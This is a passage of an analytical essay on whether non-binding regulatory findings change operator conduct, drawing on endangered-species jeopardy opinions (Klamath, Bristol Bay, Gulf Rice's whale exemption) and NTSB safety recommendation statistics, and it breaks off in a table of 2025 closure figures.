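# Whether advisory regulatory findings change operator behaviour without a statutory mandate

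## What an advisory finding is, and what counts as a change of conduct

An advisory finding is a public body's conclusion about a risk, whether published or private, that the addressee has no legal obligation to follow. Wildlife agencies issue such findings about dams, accident investigators about aircraft, and government institutes about AI models they test before release. Some change what the addressee does, and others have almost no visible effect. Two American cases about endangered animals show how widely the effects vary.

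The Bureau of Reclamation runs the Klamath Project, a federal system of lakes, dams and irrigation canals in northern California and southern Oregon. In 1992 it told the Fish and Wildlife Service that the project might affect two endangered species of fish. The Service replied with an opinion that long-term operation was likely to jeopardise both, and it proposed minimum water levels in two reservoirs. The Bureau announced that it would comply. Irrigation districts that stood to lose water then sued. *Bennett et al. v. Spear et al* (1997), the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in the case, recounts their complaint that the Bureau had run those reservoirs in essentially the same way throughout the twentieth century, a practice that ended with the opinion.

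Ships were killing North Atlantic right whales off Florida and Georgia, so the authorities recommended lower speeds. In *Response by vessel operators to protection measures for right whales Eubalaena glacialis*, Lagueux, Zani and colleagues (2011) used transponder signals to track the ships over four winters. Only 16% kept to the recommended speed, compared with 75% after a speed limit became compulsory in December 2008.

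The operator is the organisation whose conduct creates the risk. In these cases it is the Bureau or a shipping line; elsewhere it may be a bank, a hospital or an AI developer. A mandate is an enforceable legal duty on the operator to do what the finding recommends. England's Health Services Safety Investigations Body (HSSIB) makes the same distinction in *Recommendations but no action*, its report on why hospitals don't act on safety advice. In the report, a recommendation highlights a risk or a change that the recipient can act on, whereas a regulatory requirement states that the recipient "must" do something.

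### Degrees of legal force

Two forms lie between pure advice and a mandate. People who disagree about whether "voluntary" findings work often have different forms in mind.

Bare advice is the weakest form of advisory finding, and the operator may ignore it without explanation. For example, when observers sight three or more right whales outside the compulsory speed zones, or an underwater microphone detects even one, the US fisheries service asks ships to go around the area or pass through it at under 10 knots.

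Some advice carries a duty to reply. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates accidents but cannot order anyone to act on its findings. Under *Title 49* of the U.S. Code, the Secretary of Transportation must answer each NTSB recommendation in writing within 90 days, stating whether the department will adopt all of it, part of it or none. A refusal needs detailed reasons, and an adoption needs a timetable. The NTSB publishes both the recommendation and the answer. For airline operations, the Secretary also reports to Congress each year on refusals and unfinished work. Congress has put the same duty to reply on the heads of the federal pipeline safety offices for recommendations about pipeline safety. The NTSB also writes to manufacturers, airlines and trade unions, but these provisions don't require them to reply, so a single investigation can produce advice that one recipient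 must answer and another need not.

Legal backing is stronger. The finding itself does not bind, but some law makes ignoring it risky. The Klamath opinion had this backing. Federal law prohibits harming an endangered species, but an agency that keeps to the conditions attached to the wildlife service's opinion is protected from liability (Congressional Research Service, *ESA Section 7 Consultation and Cooperative Federalism*, 2026). An agency that departs from the opinion loses that protection, so the U.S. Supreme Court called the Bureau technically free to disregard the opinion, but "at its own peril".

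The strongest measure is a binding order, such as the 2008 speed rule, which requires ships of 65 feet or longer to keep to 10 knots in designated East Coast waters in certain seasons, with a few exemptions. The rule is in some doubt because the government has issued a notice of possible deregulation, to which the Marine Mammal Commission (2026), a federal advisory body, responded in May 2026.

This ranking is by legal force, and compliance need not follow the same order. NOAA Fisheries (2020), the agency responsible for the speed rule, put compliance at 81% in the 2018–19 season, but below 25% among the largest commercial vessels outside four south-eastern ports. Since some operators disobey orders while others follow advice, legal force cannot be their only consideration.

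### A yardstick for the operator's choice

Suppose that an operator compares the cost of following a finding with everything that it would forgo or suffer by refusing. It follows when

$$C \le B + R + pL + qM$$

Here *C* is what the operator gives up by following the finding, such as the irrigation water withheld at Klamath or the time a ship loses by slowing down. *B* is the operator's own gain from avoiding the harm, such as the aircraft an airline may save by heeding a warning. *R* is the loss of reputation or customers if it refuses. *L* is the legal loss (a fine, a lost lawsuit, a withheld permit) and *p* is the chance of it. *M* is how much more the operator would lose under a compulsory measure imposed later than by acting now, and *q* is the chance of that measure. Both *p* and *q* include only the chance that refusal adds, because a mandate that is coming whatever the operator does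 gives it no reason to act early.

A finding changes an operator's conduct only if it moves one of these terms far enough. It can raise *B* by giving the operator new information about the danger, and its publication can raise *R*. It can raise *p* by giving a future plaintiff evidence or removing a legal protection, and *q* by signalling that a regulator is preparing a rule.

Suppose compliance costs an operator 100, *B* is 30 and *R* is 20. The operator also faces a one in ten chance of a legal loss of 200 and a one in five chance of a later measure costing 100. The right-hand side is then 90, so the operator refuses. If a finding doubles the chance of the legal loss, the total rises to 110 and the operator complies. The same finding would not change the conduct of an operator with a cost of 150, which would refuse either way, or one with a cost of 80, which would comply without it.

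The best evidence that firms weigh something of this sort concerns agency guidance, a close relative of the advisory finding in which an agency states in general terms how it plans to use its discretion or interpret the law. For *Federal Agency Guidance and the Power to Bind*, the Yale law professor Nicholas Parrillo drew on interviews with 135 people in government, industry and campaigning organisations across eight regulatory fields. He found that firms often face overwhelming pressure to follow officially non-binding guidance. Three features of a regulatory scheme predict strong pressure: the firm needs the agency's advance approval, has a relationship with officials to protect, or employs people who themselves want the guidance followed. Parrillo found weak pressure in the Federal Trade Commission's consumer protection work and, except among large firms, in workplace safety regulation.

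Parrillo also takes the prospect of enforcement apart, and his breakdown sharpens the term *pL*. He separates the probability of detection (*d*), the cost of the proceeding whatever its outcome (*K*), the probability that the agency establishes a violation (*v*) and the sanction (*S*). Roughly, then,

$$pL = d\,(K + vS)$$

A firm may therefore have good reason to follow advice it believes is legally mistaken, because it pays *K* even if it wins. Interviews are a good way to learn about such reasons, but they are poor evidence of how common the reasons are, and agency contacts helped Parrillo find many of the interviewees.

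The inequality treats the operator as one calculating person, which is often wrong. Chen's *A “Worm’s Eye” View of the Practical Effect of Guidance*, a response to Parrillo, stresses that industries can cooperate with regulators for reasons other than legal threat or instrumental benefit. Habit and professional norms are two possible reasons. In the HSSIB report, English hospitals said they were reluctant to leave any safety recommendation undone because of the possible consequences for patients, and felt unable to reject even advice that suited their own patients badly.

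The same hospitals described themselves as "swamped". Some had received hundreds of recommendations, and different hospitals interpreted the same wording differently. Hospitals that failed to act under those conditions may have been overloaded or misunderstood the recommendation, without ever deciding to refuse it. Parts of the same organisation can also disagree. One hospital trust reported that its investigators sometimes wrote recommendations alone, and that the department concerned could then find them impracticable.

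It is hard to tell from conduct alone whether an operator misunderstood a rule or calculated that breaking it was worthwhile. In a pilot that began in Massachusetts in 2024, automatic messages alerted ships that were breaking the compulsory speed limit, and 63% of them slowed down, according to the Marine Mammal Commission. Their crews may not have realised that they were in a restricted zone, or they may have learned from the message that somebody was watching, which is a rise in *p*.

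### Reply, promise, action and fall in risk

An operator's "yes" to a finding can mean several things. A reply, a promise, an action and a fall in risk are separate outcomes, and studies that mix them will produce conflicting results about how well findings work.

In September 2022 a DHC-3 Otter seaplane crashed into the water near Mutiny Bay, Washington, killing all ten people aboard. NTSB investigators found that a lock ring was missing from the mechanism that adjusts the horizontal stabiliser, so a nut had unscrewed in flight and the pilot had lost control of the aircraft's pitch. According to the NTSB's *Safety Recommendations* page, the manufacturer, De Havilland Canada, acted on three recommendations. It revised the maintenance manual so that mechanics must replace the ring whenever they repair or dismantle the mechanism, warned all operators about unapproved seals, and rewrote the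 assembly instructions. The NTSB closed the three recommendations in April 2026, but the manufacturer's actions do not by themselves show that operators changed how they maintain the aircraft.

The NTSB's filing system tracks part of this sequence. According to its *Status Explanation*, "Open – Response Received" means that the recipient has replied and the NTSB has not yet approved an evaluation. "Open – Acceptable Response" means that the recipient's planned action would satisfy the recommendation once completed. "Closed – Acceptable Action" means that the recipient's response indicates completed action. The US Chemical Safety Board, which investigates industrial chemical accidents, similarly closes a recommendation once it has evidence of appropriate action.

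Neither scheme has a category for a fall in risk. A revised manual makes the Otter safer only if mechanics in many workshops follow it, and crashes of this type are too rare for accident counts to show soon whether it has. The NTSB said on a web page archived in 2008 that it conducts no formal studies of the costs and benefits of its recommendations. Many other bodies record less. HSSIB found that few recommendations to English hospitals require a formal response, and that nobody consistently monitors what the hospitals then do.

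Action on a finding can fail to improve safety for two further reasons. First, a warning about a whale lowers the risk only if the crew can still avoid the animal, and the Marine Mammal Commission cites research in which a large cruise ship at normal speed could take no effective action for whales detected less than 1,000 metres ahead. Second, Macrae (2025), in *Why safety recommendations don’t (always) work*, warns that mandatory or directive instructions can produce box-ticking that leaves the underlying danger in place. If Macrae is right, greater legal force could increase recorded action but reduce the safety gained from each action, and a study that measured only recorded action would miss that reduction.

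### What would have happened anyway, and which findings get made

An operator that acts after a finding may have acted anyway. The effect of a finding is the share of operators that act with it minus the share that would have acted without it, and nobody observes the second share directly. If 80% of recipients comply and 70% would have done so anyway, the finding changed the conduct of 10% of recipients.

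The NTSB's records deal with a small part of this problem. Recipients that had already complied before the recommendation arrived are classed as "Closed – Reconsidered", separate from the successes, but those that had only planned to comply are not. The Klamath case is more persuasive because the practice had gone unchanged for a long time beforehand, though this is the irrigation districts' own allegation, which the court did not need to test at that stage.

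The whale evidence is weaker on this point than the rise in speed compliance from 16% to 75% suggests. Lagueux and colleagues compared different winters, and over the same years compliance with recommended routes rose from 43% to 96% even though the routes stayed voluntary, so something besides compulsion was changing what captains did. NOAA Fisheries also found that ships in the regulated zones had slowed over time even in seasons when the limit did not apply. The rule may have created a habit, or ships may have been slowing down generally, which would have raised measured compliance without any rule. A rise of 59 percentage points is probably too large for a gradual trend to explain, but the mandate may not account for all of it.

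Public bodies choose what to recommend, and this selection also distorts the record. In 2025 the NTSB closed 67 recommendations as acceptable and 9 as unacceptable, counting each recipient separately. Leaving aside closures for other reasons, such as a recipient going out of business, the acceptance rate (the share of closed recommendations that the issuing body itself records as satisfactorily answered) was about 88%. A high rate could mean that the Board is persuasive, or equally that it asks mostly for things recipients will accept.

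Advisory bodies have good reasons to recommend things that recipients will accept. The organisations in the HSSIB group agreed that they should draft recommendations with the recipients, partly to keep them within "the art of the possible". Britain's Air Accidents Investigation Branch told the group that it used to issue hundreds of recommendations, often very direct ones. It now describes the risk and the outcome, leaves the solution to the recipient, and does not repeat rejected advice without further evidence. The NTSB chooses the advocacy priorities on its Most Wanted List partly by whether conditions are right for change. These practices may well make advice more useful, but they also raise the acceptance rate without making any operator more willing to do something it dislikes. The rate therefore means little unless one knows how burdensome the recommendations were to follow.

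### Three views of why findings work

There are three competing explanations for the record. The first is that operators comply because the law behind a finding exposes them to a legal loss if they refuse. The second is that expertise is enough, since operators learn from competent advice and care about the harm and their own reputation. The third is that operators follow advice when doing so costs little, and change costly conduct only under a mandate.

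The legal view and the expertise view differ on what would happen if a respected body kept its experts but lost its legal backing. The expertise view and the cost view differ on what happens as *C* rises. Recommended shipping routes illustrate the second disagreement. Ships that ignored the speed advice came to follow the route advice in the same waters almost without exception, though neither was mandatory. Supporters of the expertise view can point to the 96% compliance rate. Supporters of the cost view can answer that changing course probably costs a ship less than slowing down, though the study measured neither cost.

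The Klamath case distinguishes the legal view from the cost view. The Bureau adopted the reservoir levels even though no mandate compelled it to and complying meant withholding water from farms. That counts against the claim that only a mandate changes costly conduct, unless advice that an agency ignores at its own peril is effectively a mandate.

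## The view that findings work through the law behind them: jeopardy opinions on endangered species

The Bureau of Reclamation withheld water from farms at Klamath because of a Fish and Wildlife Service opinion that it was technically free to disregard. On the legal view, the opinion had this effect because of the statute behind it. Section 7 of the Endangered Species Act forbids federal agencies to put a protected species' survival at risk, and courts treat the Service's opinion as strong evidence of whether an agency is doing so. If this view is right, we would expect agencies to follow these opinions even when they doubt the biology, but to follow the same biologists' advice much less when no law backs it.

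### From a proposed project to a biological opinion

Any federal agency that carries out, funds or authorises a project must ensure that the project is not likely to jeopardise the continued existence of a listed species or damage habitat that the government has designated as critical to it. A listed species is one that the government has formally classed as endangered or threatened. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Interagency Cooperation* (1986), which governs the procedure, a project jeopardises a species if one would reasonably expect it to appreciably reduce the species' chances of both surviving and recovering in the wild. Private companies come under the procedure indirectly, because activities such as offshore drilling need a federal lease or permit.

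An agency whose project may affect a listed species consults the Fish and Wildlife Service or, for marine species, NOAA Fisheries. The consultation can begin informally, and the wildlife agency may suggest changes to the project. If both agencies then agree in writing that the project is not likely to harm the species, the consultation ends. Otherwise formal consultation follows. The acting agency describes the project and its effects, the two agencies have 90 days to consult, and the wildlife agency has another 45 days to deliver its opinion, though they can agree to extensions. Meanwhile neither the acting agency nor a company seeking a permit may commit resources irreversibly in a way that rules out less harmful versions of the project.

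In the biological opinion, the wildlife agency assesses the project's effects together with existing pressures on the species and concludes whether the project is likely to jeopardise it. A jeopardy opinion must include a reasonable and prudent alternative if the wildlife agency can find one. This changed version of the project must serve the original purpose, lie within the acting agency's legal powers and be economically and technologically feasible. The wildlife agency must also discuss possible alternatives with the acting agency and draw on its expertise. These requirements limit *C*, the cost of following the finding, so an agency's compliance with a jeopardy opinion does not show that it would follow advice however high *C* was.

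If the project can go ahead in its original or changed form, the opinion comes with an incidental take statement. "Take" includes killing, capturing, harming and harassing animals. The statement sets a limit on the take the wildlife agency expects and lists conditions, which can require no more than minor changes to the project. Take within those terms is not an offence, whether the acting agency or its permit holders cause it. If take exceeds the limit, the acting agency must reopen consultation immediately.

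The acting agency then decides whether and how to proceed. After a jeopardy opinion, it must notify the wildlife agency of its decision. If the acting agency cannot meet its duty to avoid jeopardy, it may apply for an exemption.

Exemptions come from the Endangered Species Committee, a panel of at least seven members, most of them heads of federal departments and agencies. The Congressional Research Service, in *ESA "God Squad" Exemption for Gulf Oil and Gas Activities* (2026), traces the procedure to 1978, after the listing of the snail darter, a small fish, halted construction of the Tellico Dam. Ordinarily, at least five members must agree that no reasonable and prudent alternative exists and that the project's benefits clearly outweigh those of any course that would conserve the species. The committee must also order measures to limit the damage. Under a shorter route, the committee "shall"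 grant an exemption if the Secretary of Defense finds it necessary for national security, but nobody used this route before 2026.

In November 2025 the two wildlife agencies proposed to return the consultation rules largely to their 2019 form. Among other changes, they would give up a power, added in 2024, to include in a take statement measures that offset harm to a species instead of reducing it. The proposal would change what the agencies can ask for, but not the duty to avoid jeopardy, which only Congress can remove.

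### Why agencies treat the opinion as more than advice

The irrigation districts in the Klamath case sued the Fish and Wildlife Service, although the Bureau had made the decision about the water. The government argued that the Service's opinion had not caused their loss. Scalia (1997), writing for a unanimous U.S. Supreme Court in *Bennett v. Spear*, rejected this argument. He wrote that the Service's opinion was advisory in theory but in reality had "a powerful coercive effect" on the acting agency.

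The Court reasoned that an agency that departs from the opinion must explain on the record why it disagrees with the biologists. This usually takes research on the species that an irrigation agency lacks the expertise to do, and the agency runs a substantial legal risk if its reasons turn out to be wrong. It also forfeits the take statement, which the Court described as in effect a permit. Anyone who knowingly takes a protected animal without that protection faces fines and possibly prison, so the agency's employees are personally at risk.

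The Klamath opinion changed the Bureau's legal position on the day the Service issued it, because from then on the Bureau could lawfully harm the fish only if it met the Service's conditions. A biological opinion therefore differs from documents that the Court had earlier classed as purely advisory, such as a census report to the President, which changed nobody's legal rights until the President acted on it.

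Private plaintiffs add to the pressure. The Environmental Law Reporter's *Bennett v. Spear* (1997), a summary of the decision, emphasizes the breadth of the Act's citizen-suit provision, which lets "any person" sue. An agency that disregards an opinion therefore can't count on the government's reluctance to prosecute itself to keep it out of court. In Parrillo's breakdown, the opinion raises *v*, the chance that a court finds a violation, and the range of possible plaintiffs raises *d*, the chance that somebody sues.

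This is an argument about incentives. The Court did not need to measure how agencies respond to them, because it was deciding only whether the districts could bring their case. The only evidence about behaviour was the government's statement to the Court that agencies very rarely go ahead with something that the Service considers likely to jeopardise a species. That fits the legal view, but agencies might also defer because the biologists are usually right, or because the Service can recommend only feasible alternatives.

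An agency can follow the wildlife agencies' advice and still lose in court. According to the Congressional Research Service, a federal appeals court held in March 2026 that the Environmental Protection Agency broke the Act by relying on a favourable Fish and Wildlife Service opinion when it transferred certain wetland permitting powers to Florida. The court ruled this way partly because the take statement set no limit on harm to protected animals, and the powers went back to the Army Corps of Engineers. Agencies therefore have reason to watch the statute at least as closely as the advice.

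A scheme for coal mining made the link between advice and liability unusually explicit. Some states run their own mining permit programmes under federal oversight, and the Fish and Wildlife Service could recommend measures to protect species affected by a proposed mine. A state could reject the recommendation and issue the permit if it found for itself that the mine would not jeopardise any species. But the take statement did not cover a permit issued without the Service's agreement, so the state lost its protection from liability. A federal district court later struck down the opinion behind this scheme as it applied to those states, again partly because the take statement set no numerical limit.

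### An agency that departed from the advice and won

An agency can depart from a jeopardy opinion and still win in court, so the opinion is not simply an order. The Department of the Interior did this in the 1980s, over an oil lease sale in Bristol Bay, Alaska.

About 80% of the eastern population of Pacific gray whales passed twice a year through Unimak Pass, near the sale area. In 1984 NOAA Fisheries concluded that a major oil spill at the peak of the migration was likely to jeopardise the species. It recommended excluding from the sale all tracts within 50 miles of the pass or 25 miles of the Alaska Peninsula's shore. The Secretary of the Interior excluded almost all the tracts near the pass but, along the shore, only those within 11 miles. Tribal villages, environmental groups and the State of Alaska sued.

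In *Tribal Village of Akutan v. Hodel*, the appeals court said that an agency need not adopt the wildlife agency's alternatives (Kozinski, 1989). An agency that deviates from them risks failing in its statutory duty, but it meets that duty if it takes other "reasonably adequate steps" to protect the species. Interior had required lookouts for whales during seismic tests and warned the companies that it might suspend drilling when whales came near. It had also promised further consultation before development. NOAA, the parent body of NOAA Fisheries, did not repeat the rejected recommendations in its final comments on the sale.

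The timing helped Interior too. A lease sale allowed companies to carry out only limited surveys, and they needed further approvals before exploring for oil or producing it. Kozinski considered the danger to whales at the sale stage virtually nonexistent. Interior could therefore reject part of the advice while keeping the power to follow it later.

This freedom counts against describing every reasonable and prudent alternative as a command. Still, Interior followed much of the recommendation and substituted other measures for the rest. An agency that offered the whales no protection, or that was about to approve drilling, would have had a much weaker defence. The case also illustrates *K*, the cost of a legal proceeding even to the side that wins. The suits began in December 1985, and the appeals court ruled on 5 October 1988, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Cowper v. Secretary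 of the Interior* (1989). Court orders held up the sale for much of that time. A separate claim about Alaska Natives' use of public land caused a good part of the delay, so the disagreement about whales does not account for all of it.

Other courts have described a narrower choice. In *State of Louisiana v. National Marine Fisheries Service* (2026), the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Louisiana listed only three options for Interior after a jeopardy opinion: stop the action, implement the proposed alternative or seek an exemption. Judge James D. Cain Jr. took the list from a 2007 U.S. Supreme Court decision. Read literally, the list rules out the substitutes that agencies devise themselves, which Kozinski approved, and makes a jeopardy opinion close to a mandate with a choice of ways to comply. The regulations fit Kozinski's account better, because they leave the acting agency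 to decide how to proceed in light of its legal duty. Under either account, an agency that accepts that its project will jeopardise a species cannot carry on unchanged without an exemption.

### Advice from the same biologists without legal backing

A biological opinion can also contain conservation recommendations, suggestions for reducing harm further or for gathering information about the species. These are advisory under the consultation rules, so an agency that ignores them keeps the protection of its take statement and does not have to give a reason.

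Jeopardy opinions offer a good test of the legal view because the same biologists may write a conservation recommendation and a reasonable and prudent alternative in the same document for the same reader. Expertise and reputation are nearly constant, so the main difference is legal force. If agencies carried out recommendations as often as alternatives of equal cost, the legal view would lose much of its support, but if they carried out far fewer, the expertise view would be hard to defend.

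Jeopardy opinions are hard to compare with conservation recommendations. The opinions concern threats to a species' survival, whereas a recommendation may propose a useful survey, so low uptake of recommendations might only reflect their lower stakes. The records are also uneven. An agency must report on the take it causes and announce its decision after a jeopardy opinion, but the rules contain no equivalent duty to report on conservation recommendations, so there may be little record when an agency neglects them.

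Conferences, the other advisory part of the system, concern species that the government has proposed for listing. An agency must confer with the wildlife agency if its project is likely to jeopardise such a species, but the discussions are informal and any recommendations are advisory. The ban on irreversible commitments does not apply.

Legal duties may still follow a conference. If the government lists the species before the project is complete, the acting agency must review the project and may have to begin formal consultation. The agency can also ask for the conference to follow the formal procedure from the start. The wildlife agency may then adopt the result as its biological opinion once the listing is final, provided that nothing significant has changed. The take statement takes effect only on adoption. An agency planning a dam that will take ten years to build therefore has good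 reason to follow a conference recommendation, because refusing now may mean redesigning the dam later. The term *qM* represents this background threat, which is much weaker for a project that will finish in six months.

The suggestions that wildlife agencies make during informal consultation also have some legal backing, although they look as optional as conservation recommendations. A federal agency that accepts the suggestions may obtain the written agreement that lets it avoid formal consultation, which normally takes up to 135 days. Conservation recommendations are therefore the closest thing in the system to advice without legal backing.

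### Rice's whales and oil in the Gulf

The most closely watched recent jeopardy opinion concerned the Rice's whale, which lives only in the Gulf of Mexico (now officially the Gulf of America in the US). NOAA Fisheries' best estimate is that 51 remain.

NOAA Fisheries had already concluded in 2020 that the federal offshore oil and gas programme would jeopardise the species. Environmental groups argued that the opinion understated the danger, and in August 2024 a federal court in Maryland agreed. Among other faults, the agency had underestimated the risk of oil spills and used population figures from before the 2010 Deepwater Horizon disaster. The court struck down the opinion but delayed the ruling's effect, eventually until 21 May 2025, because the industry would otherwise have lost its legal protection before the agency could write a replacement.

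In a December 2024 assessment, the two Interior Department bureaus that oversee offshore drilling disagreed with the biologists, calling a collision between an oil industry vessel and a whale so unlikely that it could be discounted. There was evidence of only one fatal collision, and it involved a cargo ship. NOAA Fisheries replied that crews may fail to notice or report a collision, so a lack of reports did not show that none had happened. The bureaus answered that the lack of reports could equally mean the existing precautions were working.

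With so few observations, NOAA Fisheries resorted to a model. In 23 years people had found one carcass with signs of a fatal collision. The agency assumed, from work on other whale species, that people find only 5% of carcasses, which implies 20 deaths, or 0.87 a year. In its draft it attributed 21% of the risk to oil and gas vessels:

$$\frac{1}{0.05} \times \frac{1}{23} \times 0.21 \times 45 \approx 8.2$$

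The agency estimated that the programme's vessels would kill or seriously injure between eight and nine whales in 45 years, and rounded this up to nine. For the final opinion, it raised the vessels' share of the risk to 27% but allowed for whales swimming out of the way, which reduced the estimate to six. It still used nine in the jeopardy analysis. It later admitted the mistake but kept its conclusion, reasoning that the death of a single female would remove about 4% of the breeding population.

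NOAA Fisheries issued the opinion on 20 May 2025. The Oil & Gas Journal's *New NMFS opinion on oil, gas operations includes jeopardy finding* (2025) noted that this was one day before the court's deadline, which had threatened continued activity in the Gulf. The alternative centred on developing technology to detect the whales and help vessels avoid them, and did not require companies to stop drilling.

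Two sets of plaintiffs sued within hours. Environmental groups went back to the Maryland court and argued that NOAA Fisheries had again underestimated the danger. Louisiana, the American Petroleum Institute and Chevron argued in a Louisiana court that the agency had exaggerated the danger.

Judge Cain ruled for Louisiana and the industry on 23 January 2026. Their best argument came from Heidi King's report for the American Petroleum Institute, which applied the 5% assumption to all seven carcasses found in the same 23 years. That implied 140 deaths in a population of about 50, which King thought implausible and probably impossible. The government responded with a longer record of 22 carcasses in 67 years, which implied about 6.5 deaths a year from all causes, and called that figure reasonable. Cain concluded that NOAA Fisheries had compounded worst-case assumptions.

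The winning side asked Cain to send the opinion back to NOAA Fisheries for correction but leave it in force, and according to the Congressional Research Service the court did so. The companies objected to the jeopardy finding, but cancelling the opinion would also have removed the take statement. They would have had little reason to preserve an opinion they believed was wrong if it had been only advice.

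The Maryland case was still pending, and a ruling for the environmental groups could have cancelled the opinion. On 13 March 2026 the Secretary of Defense, Pete Hegseth, sent the Secretary of the Interior a finding that national security required an exemption for Gulf oil and gas. According to *Endangered Species Committee Exempts Oil and Gas Activities in the Gulf*, by the Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program, Hegseth acknowledged that nothing was about to halt oil production, but argued that the government should remove the threat of cancellation without waiting for a court to rule. The committee met on 31 March, for the first time since 1992, and voted unanimously for the exemption. Members generally held that Hegseth's finding left them no discretion to refuse.

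Court rulings since then have left the exemption standing. On 29 April Cain (2026), in a further order in *State of Louisiana v. National Marine Fisheries Service*, released NOAA Fisheries from redoing the opinion because of the exemption, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judge Drops Order to Redo Whale Study After 'God Squad' Action* (2026). On 25 June the Maryland court dismissed the environmental groups' case as moot because the exemption had removed the dispute.

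Three direct challenges to the exemption then failed in the federal district court in Washington, D.C., all within eight days in November. The court held that only appeals courts can hear such cases, so it did not decide whether Hegseth's finding was sound. Nossaman's *God Squad Litigation Update* (2026) reports that environmental groups had earlier withdrawn petitions they filed directly in the appeals courts, and that they have 60 days to appeal. Oil and gas interests still have a petition before the Fifth Circuit appeals court, which is due to hear argument on 6 January 2027 on whether the committee can make protective measures a condition of an exemption.

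### What the exemption reveals about the opinion's force

A government that regarded the opinion as mere advice could have ignored it. Convening a committee that had not met for more than 30 years suggests that officials saw a legal obstacle, and the yardstick for the operator's choice shows how much one can infer from that. Let *E* be the cost of obtaining an exemption, in effort and delay. Whether an agency refuses outright or obtains an exemption, it forgoes the gain *B* from avoiding the harm and suffers the loss of reputation *R*. Only outright refusal exposes it to the legal loss and the later compulsory measure. It will therefore prefer an exemption to refusal when

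$$E < pL + qM$$

If a finding is only advice and carries no threat of later compulsion, the right-hand side is zero and an exemption is worth nothing. The government sought an exemption, which is evidence that the right-hand side was above zero, as the legal view predicts.

The exemption was easy to get (*E* was low), so it is not evidence that the legal danger was large. The committee voted eighteen days after Hegseth's finding and skipped the application, hearing and report that an ordinary exemption requires. Critics doubted that the danger was large. CBS News' *Trump administration exempts oil and gas drilling in the Gulf* quotes the law professor Patrick Parenteau, who pointed out that companies had kept exploring for and extracting oil throughout the litigation. Groups represented by the legal organisation Earthjustice argued in their complaint against the exemption that Hegseth had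 given no evidence of an irreconcilable conflict between drilling and the Act. If the critics are right, the danger (*p*) was small, but a quick exemption could still have been worth having. The government may also have wanted to show the industry its support during a war with Iran that had pushed up fuel prices.

Hegseth's finding focused on the risk that a court would cancel the opinion, and with it the take statement that protected the drilling programme from liability. The government was thus mainly trying to keep that protection, and the burden of the whale measures was secondary at most. This fits the legal view better than either of its rivals. The bureaus had not accepted the biologists' estimate of the danger to the whales, so expertise had failed to persuade them, yet the programme continued under the opinion until the exemption replaced it.

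The episode also shows that a finding dependent on a statute has force only as long as officials who can suspend the statute choose not to. The same administration that issued the jeopardy opinion exempted the industry from the Act ten months later.

Companies' behaviour after the exemption could be more informative than the exemption itself. The committee wrote in its order that existing measures to protect wildlife would continue, but the Harvard programme considers it unclear whether anyone can enforce them under the Act. The lawyers Noe, Petersen and colleagues (2026), in *Federal Court Dismisses Challenge to Key ESA Decision for Oil and Gas*, expect the measures to lose their force under the Act, and mention that some operators found the Rice's whale measures onerous. Vessels continuing to avoid the whales would support the expertise view, while a halt would support the legal and cost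 views. This test will be imperfect because the Marine Mammal Protection Act still applies to the Gulf and has no comparable exemption.

Jeopardy opinions are therefore strong evidence that law can give force to an advisory finding, but weak evidence that advice works without a mandate. At Klamath, the Bureau already had a statutory duty not to jeopardise a species, and the Service's opinion applied that duty to two reservoirs. The Bureau's costly compliance is thus consistent with the claim that operators make costly changes only under a mandate.

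For private operators, an opinion is even less like pure advice than it was for the Bureau. NOAA Fisheries addresses its opinion to the bureaus that oversee drilling, and they can turn its contents into conditions of a lease or permit. An oil company deciding how its vessels will avoid whales may therefore be deciding whether to obey its permit.

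## The view that expert findings persuade without legal force: transport accident investigators

An airline that ignores recommendations from the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) loses no permit or legal protection, and the Board can't fine it. The Board's record is therefore a better test than the wildlife agencies' record of whether expert findings persuade without legal force. According to the NTSB's *Annual Report to Congress 2025*, recipients have carried out 82% of the more than 13,000 recommendations that the Board has closed since 1967.

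Defenders of the Board say recipients accept its recommendations because it is independent and technically skilled, and because people speak candidly to investigators who cannot punish them. Critics reply that recipients accept the cheap recommendations and delay the costly ones.

### From an accident to a closed recommendation

Congress created the National Transportation Safety Board in 1967. It separated the Board from the Department of Transportation in 1974 because the Department regulates transport, and an accident investigation may expose faults in the Department's own work. The President nominates the Board's five members and the Senate confirms them. The members vote on every recommendation before the Board publishes it.

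Organisations involved in an accident can take part in the National Transportation Safety Board's investigation. After a commuter train and a freight train collided at Chatsworth, California, in 2008, the participants included both railroads, the federal rail regulator and the crews' unions, according to the Belfer Center's *The result of 50 years of NTSB investigations and advocacy*. The Board addresses each recommendation to the organisation it considers best able to act, and can do so before the investigation ends if the danger is urgent.

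The NTSB asks every recipient of a safety recommendation to reply within 90 days, the deadline that binds the Secretary of Transportation, or within 30 days if the recommendation is urgent, according to its *Responding to our Safety Recommendations*.

The Board then judges the reply. Under the definitions in the NTSB's *Safety Recommendations Database*, a recipient can satisfy the Board by reaching the same goal in a different way. If the recipient persuades the Board that the proposal would not work or would create new problems, the Board closes the recommendation as "reconsidered". If the recipient disagrees and further argument seems pointless, the Board records an "unacceptable action". It may do the same when a recipient takes too long. The Board's internal guidance generally allows three to five years, or six to ten if the change needs legislation or regulation, according to *National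 Transportation Safety Board* (2020), a report by GAO, which audits federal agencies for Congress.

From 1990 the Board also published a Most Wanted List of the improvements for which it would campaign hardest. GAO described how senior staff ranked candidates for the 2019–20 list. They scored each issue from 1 to 5 on four criteria and weighted the scores:

$$\text{total} = 4(\text{risk}) + 2(\text{likelihood of success}) + 2(\text{outside support}) + (\text{number of open recommendations})$$

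Success meant closing the recommendations within two years. Staff planned to forward any issue that scored at least 30 points out of 45. An issue with top marks for risk and for open recommendations, but the lowest marks for likely success and outside support, would have scored 29 and missed the threshold. Staff and Board members could and did override the scores, but the formula still steered the Board's campaigning towards changes that recipients were likely to make.

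The Board retired the list in 2023 and now publicises recent successes each month. Roggow (2025) calls this shift intriguing in *Exploring National Transportation Safety Board Aviation Modality Recommendations*.

### What the acceptance rate counts

The acceptance rate in the NTSB's *Safety Recommendations Statistical Information* hardly changed between 1988 and 2008, going from 80.5% to 82.2% and never exceeding 82.5%. Figures this steady are almost certainly running totals since 1967, so even a very bad year would barely change them. For 2025 alone, the annual report lists 113 acceptable closures and 12 unacceptable ones, a rate of 90%. The lower counts on the Board's website give 88%.

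Because the rate covers only closed recommendations, a recipient that delays for years does not lower it until the Board gives up. The annual report's figures for federal agencies show how much this matters:

| Recipient | Closed as acceptable, 2025 | Closed as unacceptable, 2025 | Acceptance rate | Open with an unacceptable response, end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) | 9 | 6 | 60% | 60 |
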